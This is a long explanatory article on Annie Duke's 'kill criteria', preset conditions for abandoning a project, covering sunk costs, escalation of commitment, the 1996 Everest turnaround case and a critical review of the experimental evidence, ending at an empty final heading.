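# Kill criteria: Annie Duke's conditions, set in advance, for quitting

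## What a kill criterion is and how Annie Duke builds one

A kill criterion is a condition, set before a project starts or early on, under which the people running it will abandon it. A company might decide in January to drop a new app unless 1,000 people are paying for it by June. Product developers used the term to mean the grounds on which a company would end a project before Annie Duke popularized it with her book *Quit: The Power of Knowing When to Walk Away* (2022).

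Duke studied cognitive psychology at the University of Pennsylvania and then played poker professionally until 2012, winning over $4 million in tournaments, according to her publisher, Penguin Random House. In *Quit* she argues that people stick with failing products, jobs and wars for too long, partly because they admire grit and look down on quitters. She also argues that quitting at the right time is a skill anyone can practise.

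Kill criteria borrow several ideas from psychology and economics. A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. *Escalation of commitment* means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes it as especially common in large technology projects. *Precommitment* is deciding now how one will act later. A *commitment device* is a precommitment backed by a penalty or restriction that makes it hard to break. An *implementation intention* is a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". A kill criterion is a precommitment, usually in the form of an implementation intention in which Y is quitting.

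### State and date

Duke's formula for a kill criterion is "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." It appears in *Grit or Quit?*, an interview in First Round Review, the magazine of the venture fund where she advises on decisions. The state should be something another person could check. The date stops a founder from asking for one more month again and again.

Duke doesn't always pair a state with a date. In her poker example in Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit*, she leaves once she is down $2,000, with no date attached. Most of the conditions in Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, a short guide based on her book, also have no date. For example, a poker player keeps playing unless much better opponents sit down or the player is tired or upset.

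In Lux Capital's *Why quitters are heroes with "Quit" author Annie Duke*, Duke explains why the condition should be set in advance by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that the worst time to make a decision is when you're in it. Someone who bought a stock at $50 and now sees it at $40 can still hope to get back to $50, and selling ends that hope. When choosing a selling price before buying, the same person has no loss to avoid. This explanation is a testable hypothesis about how people behave.

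### From imagined failure to a number

Duke argues that people grade goals pass or fail by whether they reach the finish line, so a runner who stops at mile 20 of a marathon feels like a failure, while someone who never entered does not. Her stock example is Siobhan O'Keeffe, who broke her leg at mile 8 of the 2019 London Marathon and kept running to the end. Duke recommends adding an "unless" to every goal when setting it, to state the conditions for quitting.

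To find the right "unless", the team imagines that six months have passed and the project has failed, then asks what the early signs were. Psychologists call this exercise a premortem. Duke has done it with salespeople, who imagine that they bid for a customer's business and lost, then ask what they had seen along the way. They might never have got a decision-maker into a meeting, or the customer's invitation to bid might have matched a competitor's product a little too closely. The customer might also have wanted to talk about price at the first meeting and had no interest in a demonstration, which suggests the customer was collecting a rival bid to push another supplier's price down. Salespeople can list such signs easily when no particular deal is at stake, but in the middle of one they tend to insist that they can still win. The Wharton guide turns one of the signs into a criterion: pursue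 the lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room".

A sign is more useful if it appears early and has a number attached. For example, a founder may think that a new salesperson will fix the company's revenue, but each sale takes six months to close. Duke doesn't want to wait that long, because by then the founder may have another tweak to propose. If the new hire is any good, new prospects should start to appear within a month. So the founder and an adviser agree on how many, write the number down, and meet again in a month.

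Duke gives an important role to an adviser, whom she calls a "quitting coach". Her model is the investor Ron Conway, whose practice she describes in First Round Review's *Why everything we've been taught about quitting is wrong*. When Conway decides that a company isn't worth the founder's time and the founder replies that it can still turn around, Conway agrees, then asks what turning it around would look like, and by when. They set benchmarks together and review them some weeks later. He agrees as a tactic, because a founder told to quit today will defend the company as part of their identity, whereas a test six weeks away feels like something another person will face. Conway also gets permission to give his unwelcome advice later.

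Duke concedes that this wastes some time, since the coach may see the answer on day one. But she thinks spending another $100,000 before reaching the right decision is better than spending $600,000. She also says a coach sees clearly because he isn't in the situation with the founder. This doesn't fully apply to Conway, since an investor usually has money in the company.

### Monkeys first

Duke says the first criterion should test the part of the project that might prove impossible. She takes this idea from Astro Teller, who runs X, Google's laboratory for very ambitious projects. His example is an act in which a monkey juggles flaming torches on a pedestal in the town square. Anybody can build a pedestal, but nobody knows whether the monkey can learn to juggle, so the team should train the monkey first. If it can't learn, the pedestal is useless. Building the pedestal first would teach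 the team nothing, since they already knew they could do it, and the sunk cost would make it harder to give up on the monkey.

Duke's cautionary example is California's high-speed railway. By her account, the state approved a $9 billion bond in 2008 for a line that would cost about $33 billion and open by 2020, then started with flat land between Madera and Fresno. The hard part was getting through two mountain ranges, and in 2022 that was still unsolved and the projected cost was $105 billion. A criterion such as "lay the first stretch of track by 2015" would not have helped, because engineers could meet it whether or not the line could get through the mountains.

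Duke also allows some criteria to stop a project automatically and others to trigger a review, in which the team looks for more information before it decides. She is inconsistent about which is the default. In *Grit or Quit?* she says that missing a benchmark means you're going to quit, and a few paragraphs later that a founder who misses one needs to think about quitting or pivoting. Lenny, in *This will make you a better decision-maker*, summarises her advice as a commitment to "reassess or pivot". A team that doesn't say in advance whether a miss means quitting or reassessing will probably only reassess.

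### The turnaround time on Everest, 1996

Duke's main example is the New Zealand guide Rob Hall, who was leading a party of paying clients up Mount Everest on 10 May 1996. Guides there set a turnaround time, when everyone must head down however close the summit is, because climbers who summit late have to descend a narrow ridge in the dark. Duke said in her Lux Capital interview that Hall's was 1 p.m. Three of his clients, Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke, were stuck in a queue of climbers at about 11:30 when Hall told them that the top was three hours away, which meant arriving at 2:30. They turned round and survived. Hall reached the summit at 2 p.m. and waited there until 4 for another client, Doug Hansen, and both men died.

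Jon Krakauer, a journalist and another of Hall's clients, was on the mountain that day. His magazine article *Into Thin Air* (1996), which he later expanded into a book, supports the outline of Duke's account. The three men turned back at 11:30. Hall reached the top at 2:10 and Hansen some time after 3, though a timeline based on the book, Mission-Centered Solutions' *Case Study* (2010), puts Hansen still below the summit at 4. Duke is wrong that Hansen collapsed and died on arrival. Hall radioed for oxygen for them both at 4:31, and they were apparently still struggling down the ridge in the early hours of the next morning.

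The turnaround time is less certain than Duke makes it sound. In Krakauer's article, Hall repeatedly lectures his clients on turning back and tells them that the time would "probably be 1 P.M." In the book, Krakauer wrote that Hall still hadn't announced it by midmorning on summit day. *Factual Errors and Journalistic Lapses in Into Thin Air by Jon Krakauer* (2025), a critic's list, counters that passage with Kasischke's view that 1 p.m. was fixed beforehand. Scott Fischer's team, which climbed the same day, had apparently agreed on a later time. Fox (1997), in *A Time To Live, A Time To Die*, remembers 2 p.m., and recalls reaching the top at 2:15 and thinking it "close enough". In National Geographic, the climber Ed Viesturs, who was watching through a telescope from a lower camp, calls 2 p.m. the standard hour. Hall waited on the summit past any turnaround time that anyone remembers.

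The vague deadline makes the episode a better lesson in kill criteria. A time that is "probably" 1 p.m. is easy to stretch, but it was still useful to Hutchison and his companions. They compared it with a forecast of their arrival and saw an hour and a half early that they would miss it, the kind of early warning Duke wants from a leading indicator.

Hall understood the rule well. A few days earlier he had praised a Swedish climber, Göran Kropp, for turning back about an hour from the top. The year before, he had turned Hansen back around 330 vertical feet short of the summit, then talked him into returning at a discount. Krakauer speculates that this made it especially hard for Hall to refuse him again. The turnaround time was an imposed rule for the clients but a self-set rule for Hall, and nobody on the mountain had the authority to hold him to it.

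The case for turning back rests on the odds as they stood at 11:30, and the later deaths don't prove that 1 p.m. was the right hour. Schaffer (2026), in *I wish I'd never gone*, puts the toll that night at eight climbers. But all six of Fischer's clients who went for the top reached it after 1 p.m. and survived, and Krakauer thought that if the storm had come two hours later, probably nobody would have died. Hutchison, Taske and Kasischke would then have given up a summit that each had paid as much as $70,000 to attempt, and people would have called them timid.

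### Milestones, deadlines and reviews

Milestones, deadlines and scheduled reviews can all look like kill criteria. Suppose a start-up writes down "40 customers by the end of month three". If that is a milestone, the team hasn't said what it will do if it falls short. A deadline adds some pressure, but a team that misses one usually asks for more time. With a scheduled review, the team agrees to meet at the end of month three and ask whether the project is still worth doing, but it doesn't specify the state in which it would quit. Duke recommends these reviews too, and the Wharton guide lists them as a separate step, because circumstances and preferences change in ways that nobody wrote a criterion for.

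The target becomes a kill criterion when the team adds "or we stop". Hall's kill criterion was not a commitment device, because a kill criterion becomes one only if breaking it carries a penalty, such as an investor withholding the next payment unless the team has the 40 customers.

### A worked example

Duke's test for quitting is expected value, the average result of making the same bet many times. She would quit when continuing has a lower expected value than the alternatives. The invented example below shows how a kill criterion helps apply this test.

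A start-up's project has a 30% chance of being viable. If viable it is worth $500,000, and otherwise nothing. Finishing it takes another $100,000, all of it due after month three. (Earlier spending is a sunk cost and stays out of the sums.) A viable project reaches 40 customers by month three with probability 0.8, an unviable one with probability 0.1. The team decides to stop if it misses the mark. Out of 100 such projects, this is what happens on average:

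| | Reach 40 customers | Miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Unviable | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Before month three, the expected return is 0.30 × $500,000 = $150,000, which is more than the $100,000 still to pay. After a miss, the chance that the project is viable falls to 6 ÷ 69, or about 9%, and the expected return falls to about $43,000. Stopping is then right, because the expected return is less than the $100,000 still to pay.

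But 6 of the 30 viable projects also miss the mark, so a team that follows the rule will end them too. Ending a project that would have been worth continuing is a *false stop*, and each one loses $400,000 of profit. The rule is still more profitable than finishing every project. Finishing all 100 would bring in $15 million and cost $10 million, a gain of $5 million. Finishing only the 31 that reach the mark brings in $12 million and costs $3.1 million, a gain of $8.9 million.

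The benefit comes from the gap between 0.8 and 0.1. A pedestal, in Teller's sense, is a mark that viable and unviable projects reach equally often, so reaching one leaves a team's chance of success at 30%.

The starting estimate matters just as much. After the same miss, a founder who had started at a 60% chance of viability would still put it at 25% and the expected return at $125,000, and by those figures should carry on. Duke's advice to look up base rates, meaning how often similar ventures succeed, helps set that estimate. An adviser who has watched a few hundred start-ups is better placed than the founder to supply the 30%, and it is much easier to argue about that number in month zero than in month three.

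## Do people quit too late?

Kill criteria are worth setting only if people who decide in the moment tend to quit too late. Psychologists have widely believed since the 1970s that they do. The classic experiments behind this belief are weaker than their reputation, but some evidence from real decisions supports it.

### Staw's experiment and its replications

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 University of Illinois undergraduates make financial decisions for a struggling company with a consumer division and an industrial division. Some chose which division would get $10 million of research money, and Staw told the rest that an earlier financial officer had chosen. Everyone saw five years of invented results, in which one division had recovered and the other had sunk further. They then split another $20 million between the two. There were four groups, one for each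 combination of who had made the first choice and whether the funded division had recovered.

Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division after bad results, but only 46% (about $9.2 million) after good ones. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited someone else's choice. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that people who picked the failing division back it again to avoid admitting a mistake.

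Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, and found none. Their 96 participants put an average of 46% into the failing division, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993). Armstrong and his colleagues had expected a robust effect. They adapted Staw's case materials, replacing research spending with advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons on 365 business students. In five, people gave their division more after good results than after bad. The two exceptions were advertising decisions in which the results covered five quarters instead of five years, and neither difference was statistically significant. Giving an advertising campaign more than 15 months to work also isn't obviously a mistake.

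The closest replication is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), which repeated Staw's task with 400 people online. The table shows the average share of the $20 million that people put into a division they had chosen themselves.

| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw | 64.8% | 46.0% |
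| Singer and Singer | 46% | not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

Dhanda and colleagues call their result partial support for Staw because responsibility affected how much money people allocated. After bad results, people who had chosen the division themselves gave it $8.41 million, against $6.99 million from people who had inherited the choice. But the gap was wider after good results, $11.49 million against $9.02 million, and self-justification should have its strongest effect after a failure. Prior preference explains this pattern better. Somebody who picks the consumer division has reasons for liking it and still has them five years later, while somebody assigned to it at random may have preferred the other division from the start.

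Even Staw's original results don't show that anyone made a bad decision. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students didn't have enough information to tell which division would earn more, so a sensible person could have backed either. In one of their own experiments, 61% of participants said they wanted more information.

Later researchers have added other causes. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues on the influence of anticipated regret. Regret can push either way, since a manager may fear having kept a failure or having dropped a success. But Dhanda and colleagues also reran a well-known 2007 experiment in which personal responsibility and the prospect of regret had increased escalation, and could not reproduce the result. Two 2024 experiments by Lee and colleagues, summarised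 by Nickel and colleagues, are more promising. People escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for goals someone had assigned them, and least for goals they had inherited. Responsibility did not explain the difference.

### Money already spent

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) studied people who had spent their own money, unlike Staw's students, who were spending a company's imaginary money. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay $15, $13 or $8. Everyone got the same ticket, so the price should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

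This is a small result to rely on so heavily. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people who were buying as couples, which left fewer than 20 in each group. Both first-half comparisons are only just significant on a one-sided test, and the price had no significant effect in the analysis of the whole season. People who got $7 off also went about as often as people who got $2 off, though we would expect them to go less often if attendance depends on the size of the sunk cost.

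The fading over the season fits a wider pattern, though. Pooling 98 measurements of the sunk cost effect gives clear evidence that it exists and suggests that it weakens with time when people are deciding whether to use something they have already bought.

In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then noticed that both were on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and couldn't return either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

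Arkes and Blumer think people stick with things they have paid for because they don't want to feel wasteful. They also use prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. In Arkes and Blumer's example, a man has paid $12 for a football ticket and is about to leave for the game when a blizzard begins. Suppose a loss of *x* dollars hurts by the square root of *x*, and sitting in the snow is as unpleasant as losing $12. Suppose also that the game is just good enough to make up for the snow, so a friend with a free ticket would be indifferent between going and staying at home. The game is then worth 3.5 units of pleasure, the square root of 12. If the man who paid stays at home, he is down 3.5. If he goes, he has lost the equivalent of $24, which hurts 4.9, but the game gives him back 3.5.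 That leaves him down only 1.4, so he goes.

Other sunk cost experiments have replicated better than Staw's, though often with smaller effects. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, reran three scenarios about avoiding waste with 659 people. Two of the effects replicated, one at a little over half its original size and the other at well under half. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, tested an earlier finding that the sunk cost effect is weaker for time than for money, and found support for it in the first of three studies. If that holds outside the laboratory, a founder who has given up two years of evenings may find it easier to quit than one who has put in savings.

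A sunk cost can also make people stop. Someone who loses a theatre ticket on the way to the play has the same choice as someone who loses the same sum in cash: buy a ticket or go home. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* reports a replication in which 90% of people would buy a ticket after losing $10, but only 77% would buy a second one after losing the first. Presumably the play now feels too expensive. Sunk costs can therefore distort a decision in either direction, and the case for kill criteria depends on their making people carry on more often than stop.

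### Nearly finished

Arkes and Blumer got their most dramatic result by asking about an aircraft company. The company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, and the project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would pay for the last 10%. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed putting $1 million into such a plane. Only 10 out of 60 agreed.

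But the first company had nearly finished a plane, and the second hadn't started one. Arkes and Blumer raised the employee's proposal to $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 agreed, but this doesn't separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of progress already made. A cleaner test would be to give someone a nine-tenths-finished plane for free and ask whether they would pay to complete it.

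*Too Close to Quit* (Garland and Conlon, 1998) and *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project* (Boehne and Paese, 2000) varied the amount already spent on a project separately from how close it was to completion. Being close to the end made people carry on, while the amount already spent made little or no difference.

Being close to the end is often a good reason to continue. In the start-up example above, the expected return after a missed target was about $43,000, so the team should stop if finishing would cost another $100,000 but continue if it would cost only $30,000. Continuing because the end is near is a mistake when the finished product isn't worth even the remaining cost, as with a plane when a rival already has a better one, or when the team has done the easy part (building the pedestal) but not the hard part (training the monkey).

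### Is it irrational to count sunk costs?

In 1981 Senator Sasser defended a half-built canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, on the grounds that stopping would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Economists usually treat this as a plain error. The argument runs:

1. A choice should depend only on how the outcomes of the options differ.
2. The money already spent is the same whichever option one takes.
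3. So the money already spent is no reason to prefer one option to another.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people who seem to be honouring sunk costs often have good reasons. One is that past spending can provide information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that your keys are in a desk with ten equally likely drawers, so that each drawer has a 5% chance of holding them. After nine empty drawers, the chance that they are in the tenth is about 9%, which makes it a better bet than the first drawer was. But the chance that they are in the desk at all has fallen from 50% to about 9%. Past effort can therefore be a reason to go on or to give up, depending on what it has ruled out. This is consistent with the argument for ignoring sunk costs, because the information belongs in the estimate of the project's future chances, and counting the spending separately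 would still be a mistake.

Reputation is another of their reasons. A contractor who abandons jobs will find it harder to get new ones, and this future consequence can be weighed like any other. But the reputation at stake may be the manager's rather than the firm's. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may rationally support a project that the firm ought to drop. Explaining the sunk cost fallacy to this manager would achieve nothing, because they aren't confused about sunk costs.

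Thomas Kelly (2004) makes the most interesting objection in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*. People can't change how much they gave up for a project, but they may still be able to affect whether they gave it up in vain. A scientist who has spent ten years on a vaccine can reasonably want those years to have come to something, and in that case the difference between her options depends partly on the past. Ryan Doody (2019) defends a similar idea in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*. He argues that people reasonably care about the story others could tell about their lives, and that finishing a project can keep an earlier decision from looking like a blunder.

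Kelly and Doody seem right that wanting to vindicate earlier work isn't irrational, but acting on that wish often means giving up a lot. By continuing after the missed target, the start-up founder would give up about $57,000 in expected value for a 9% chance of vindication. Someone might happily pay that out of their own savings, but it is much harder to justify asking an investor or a charity's donors to pay it.

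### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt has made the best attempt to find out whether people wait too long to quit when the decision is a big one. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website he launched in 2013 for people who couldn't make up their minds. They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and the site tossed a virtual coin. Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job.

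A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. Two months later, those whose toss came up "change" were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those whose toss came up "stay put". For important decisions, the gap was 11 points.

People who made an important change were about a point happier on a ten-point scale than those who didn't, but that could be because people with better prospects are more willing to change. Levitt avoids this problem by comparing the groups that the coin created at random. He divides the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share who made the change. If one group were 0.1 points happier and 10 percentage points more likely to have changed, he would estimate that the change itself added one point. For important decisions, the estimated gain was positive but not statistically significant after two months, and large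 and significant after six. The estimated gains from quitting a job and from breaking up were both large at six months. Less important decisions, such as dieting or dyeing one's hair, had no estimated gain as a group.

There are several reasons to be cautious about Levitt's results. He found most of his volunteers through Freakonomics, his popular economics brand, and they may not be typical, since they were willing to let a coin toss decide matters as serious as divorce. He received 13,935 surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, partly because he closed the study before 3,655 people were due their second one. People who had obeyed the coin were more likely to reply, which he thinks accounts for about a fifth of its apparent effect on behaviour. He also asked friends and relatives how happy the participants were. Their answers showed a similar gap between people who had changed and people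 who hadn't, but there were too few answers to check the causal estimate. That estimate divides the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the 11-point difference in how many people made a change, so any error in the happiness difference is multiplied by about nine. "Change" also included starting a business and having a child, so the overall result for important decisions isn't only about quitting.

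The result also applies only to people on the fence. Undecided people should do about equally well on average whether they leave or stay, so if they do better by leaving, they were probably slow to leave. But people who like their jobs don't toss a coin over whether to quit, so Levitt's data don't show what would happen if they quit. The study supports a kill criterion that makes a wavering founder stop a few months earlier, but not one so strict that it ends projects whose teams still have good reason to believe in them.

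### Grit, and quitting too early

The best-known case for persistence comes from the psychologist Angela Duckworth. *Grit* (Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues, 2007) defined the trait as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and found that grittier cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were more likely to complete their first summer of training. *Much Ado about Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled results from 88 samples and about 67,000 people, and found that grit was only moderately related to performance and retention. It also found that grit overlapped very heavily with conscientiousness, a trait psychologists had been measuring for decades. The half of the grit scale that measures perseverance predicted performance better than the half that measures consistency of interests, and it helped predict academic performance even after controlling for conscientiousness.

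Duke replies that grit helps people stick to hard things whether or not they are worth doing. This seems correct, and the West Point result doesn't contradict it, because finishing the training doesn't show that staying was the right choice for a cadet.

Duke accepts that people sometimes quit too early, and cites New York taxi drivers. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) found that drivers worked shorter hours on days when fares were plentiful, as if they went home once they had made a certain amount. If so, they were quitting early on the days when another hour paid best. A daily income target is a stopping rule set in advance, so a bad rule would have caused the harm. But *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2015) used five years of New York taxi trip records and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more.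 *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) then supported part of the original idea, with evidence that money earned recently in a shift makes a driver more likely to stop than money earned hours before does.

In business, quitting too late is easier to see than quitting too early. Nickel and colleagues cite estimates that between 40% and over 80% of the projects that firms pursue in certain industries fall short of expectations, and note that promising projects dropped too soon are harder to count. These failure rates don't prove that firms quit too late. A company that finished all 100 start-up projects in the earlier example would see 70 fail and still come out $5 million ahead. If it used the 40-customer rule instead, it would end six projects that would have succeeded, and it would probably never find out which ones.

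## Does a stopping condition set in advance work?

People who can't decide whether to quit seem to wait too long, but that doesn't mean writing a rule beforehand will make them stop. The two experiments that come closest to testing this had conflicting results for rules that people set for themselves. Rules set by someone else worked better, although a later experiment found that even those can backfire.

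### Who sets the rule

In 1992 Barry Staw, who had run the original escalation experiment, and Itamar Simonson compared six techniques for reducing escalation. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises the results. In one technique, which is very close to a kill criterion, people wrote down minimum targets and accepted that missing them would lead to a change of policy. People who did this put less money into a failing course of action. Making people less worried about justifying themselves also helped, as did telling them that others would judge how they made the decision. Listing the pros and cons of each option didn't help. Telling people that others would judge their original investment by its results made escalation worse.

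*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five aids on senior executives who had to decide whether to stop a failing new product. Stressing the uncertainties and what could go wrong didn't help much. Neither did stressing other uses for the money, or asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. The two most effective aids were committing executives to a predetermined rule and handing the decision to a new person, which worked marginally better. None of the five completely removed the bias toward continuing.

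The two experiments may conflict partly because they measured different things. Simonson and Staw measured how much money people allocated, while the executives chose between stopping and continuing. A target that leads a manager to invest $6 million instead of $8 million would count as a success in the first experiment and a failure in the second. Since a kill criterion is supposed to make people stop, the executives' result is the better guide.

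According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding and colleagues argue that managers distort information to justify their commitment, so the procedures that rely least on information work best. Managers who believe they can control the uncertainties also tend to carry on. This explains why better information didn't help, but it doesn't explain the results for self-set rules, which also rely on little information. Presumably some executives set themselves an easy target or felt free to change a rule they had written.

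Simonson and Staw's results are also less secure than they once seemed. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the study, which it records as a failure, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. That attempt was about accountability, and the atlas lists no replication of the result on minimum targets.

### Bringing in someone new

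Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested a change of decision maker on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. In their scenario, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million order and had spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the last $40,000 would give a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000, an expected return of $20,000. Unlike Staw's students, these employees therefore had enough information to see that stopping was the better choice.

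The researchers told half of the participants that they had approved the spending themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. They found only conditional support for the idea that people who inherit a project escalate less. Telling people that the original decision had been sensible, which is similar to a technique that worked for Simonson and Staw, did not reduce escalation.

In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin help explain why bringing in a new person doesn't fully prevent escalation. They asked managers to assess a new product before launch and again after it had been on the market. In their model, a manager's updated estimate of something like market share is a weighted sum of three things: the new figures, the earlier estimate, and the manager's overall opinion of the product at launch. The overall opinion should have no weight, because liking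 a product isn't further evidence about its market share. They found that this misuse of early optimism drove escalation, and that people could escalate without having been involved in the original decision.

A replacement may therefore be little better than the person they replace if they have read and believed the launch forecast. The same is true of Duke's quitting coach if the coach is an investor persuaded by the founder's pitch.

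### Just missing the mark

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found that an imposed rule can make things worse. MBA students read a case, adapted from one Boulding and colleagues used, about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Liang told some of them that a new product's market share had to be at least 25%, and gave the others no minimum. After two years the share was 23.75% and falling. The table shows how many chose to continue.

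| | With the 25% rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who had launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| New decision makers | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Everyone | 72.6% | 50.8% |

The difference among people who had launched the product was not statistically significant. But the rule made new decision makers almost twice as likely to continue with a product that had just failed it. In a second experiment, Liang set the minimum at 10%, said the company should end the project if it fell short, and gave the product 9.5%. New decision makers continued 56% of the time with the rule and 25% without it.

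Liang attributes the effect to the minimum becoming a goal in its own right. It is easier to reach than the company's real goal, and people are reluctant to give up on a goal when they are close to it. Another, simpler reason may be that a newcomer learns from a 25% minimum what the company can accept, so 23.75% looks like a small problem. Without the minimum, the newcomer can only compare 23.75% with the more ambitious original plan.

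Liang did not test products that missed the minimum by a long way, so the rule might still have helped to stop those. A start-up with a target of 40 customers can easily argue that it has nearly made it if it has 38, but will find that hard to argue if it has 12.

### Stop, or think about stopping?

Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, compared two plans much like Duke's automatic stop and her review. They gave 183 people at the University of Hamburg a general knowledge test and let them choose, as their strategy, how many questions would appear on each screen. Everyone had to justify their choice in writing, because earlier research had found that this makes people reluctant to change course.

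One group then started the test. A second group first repeated a resolution to work only with the best strategy. The other two groups repeated the resolution and added an implementation intention for what to do if they received disappointing feedback. One of these groups planned to switch strategy, and the other planned to think about how things had been going.

After ten screens, the computer displayed a message that it needed time to calculate a score, and the test continued for ten more. During those ten, results improved sharply for half the participants and collapsed for the other half. Everyone then received a mediocre score for the *first* ten screens and could switch. The table shows how many switched.

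| | After a decline | After an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No resolution or plan | 39% | 32% |
| Resolution only | 39% | 36% |
| Plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Plan to think | 70% | 35% |

The resolution on its own had almost no effect. The plan to switch worked like an automatic stop, and people followed it about equally often whether or not their results had since improved. The plan to think worked like a review trigger. It led to a lot of switching when results were getting worse, but no more than usual when they were getting better.

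In an earlier pilot study, people with a plan to switch abandoned their strategy more often than other participants, although they were no more dissatisfied with it. This is encouraging for kill criteria because it suggests that a plan can lead someone to quit a project even if they haven't lost faith in it.

The second experiment added time pressure. Henderson and colleagues asked 48 people at New York University to imagine a commute that kept making them late for work, then to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to change how they travelled. Without time pressure, the average ratings were similar, at 4.50 with the plan to switch and 4.58 with the plan to think. When people had five and a half seconds to answer, the average rose to 6.67 with the plan to switch and fell to 4.08 with the plan to think, although the fall was not statistically significant.

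A review trigger seems better when a team has useful recent evidence and time to look at it. An automatic stop seems better when people have to decide in a hurry, as Rob Hall did on Everest.

These experiments are small. The first had about 23 people in each cell of the table, so the gap between 39% and 58% is about four people. The second had 12 people per group and no group without a plan. In the first experiment, the strategies had no real effect on anyone's score, so it measured whether people switched but not whether they were right to. The researchers supplied the plans, so the results don't show that people can write good ones for themselves.

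There is much more evidence on implementation intentions in general. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) pooled 642 tests and found small to medium benefits. But Henderson and colleagues note that research on pursuing goals has concentrated on how people start and keep going. A plan to go to the gym helps people do something they want to do, whereas a plan to close a company has to overcome their wish to continue.

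### Can people follow their own rules?

Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025), in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, let people choose the rule. They showed 143 online participants sequences of ten boxes, each with a number inside. Participants tried to pick the box with the highest number and could not go back to one they had passed over. Some had to state, before seeing each number, the lowest they would accept. The computer enforced this threshold for one group, while another group could ignore it.

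The group that could ignore its thresholds followed them 20.7% of the time. When participants ignored a threshold, they usually passed on a number high enough to accept, hoping for something better. They were right to be sceptical of their thresholds, since they found the best box 40% of the time when they ignored them and 18% when they followed them. People who never set thresholds did best, finding the best box 46% of the time, compared with 38% for people with binding thresholds and 34% for people with non-binding ones.

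Looking for the best box is quite different from deciding whether to quit a project. The participants hadn't spent years on a box, and a threshold set seconds beforehand gives little protection from how someone feels at the time. But they got better at the task over 50 rounds without getting better at setting thresholds, so practice alone may not teach people to write good rules, and a founder usually gets far fewer than 50 attempts.

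A commitment device is meant to keep people from ignoring their own rules, and there is good evidence that it can change behaviour outside the laboratory. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were still 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

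The smokers already knew that stopping was the right decision, but a founder writing a criterion in month zero doesn't know whether stopping in month three will be right. A penalty makes the founder more likely to obey the criterion even when it is wrong. A large penalty therefore makes sense only for a rule the founder has good reason to trust, and it is hard to have much trust in an untested number.

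### Gates and funding rounds

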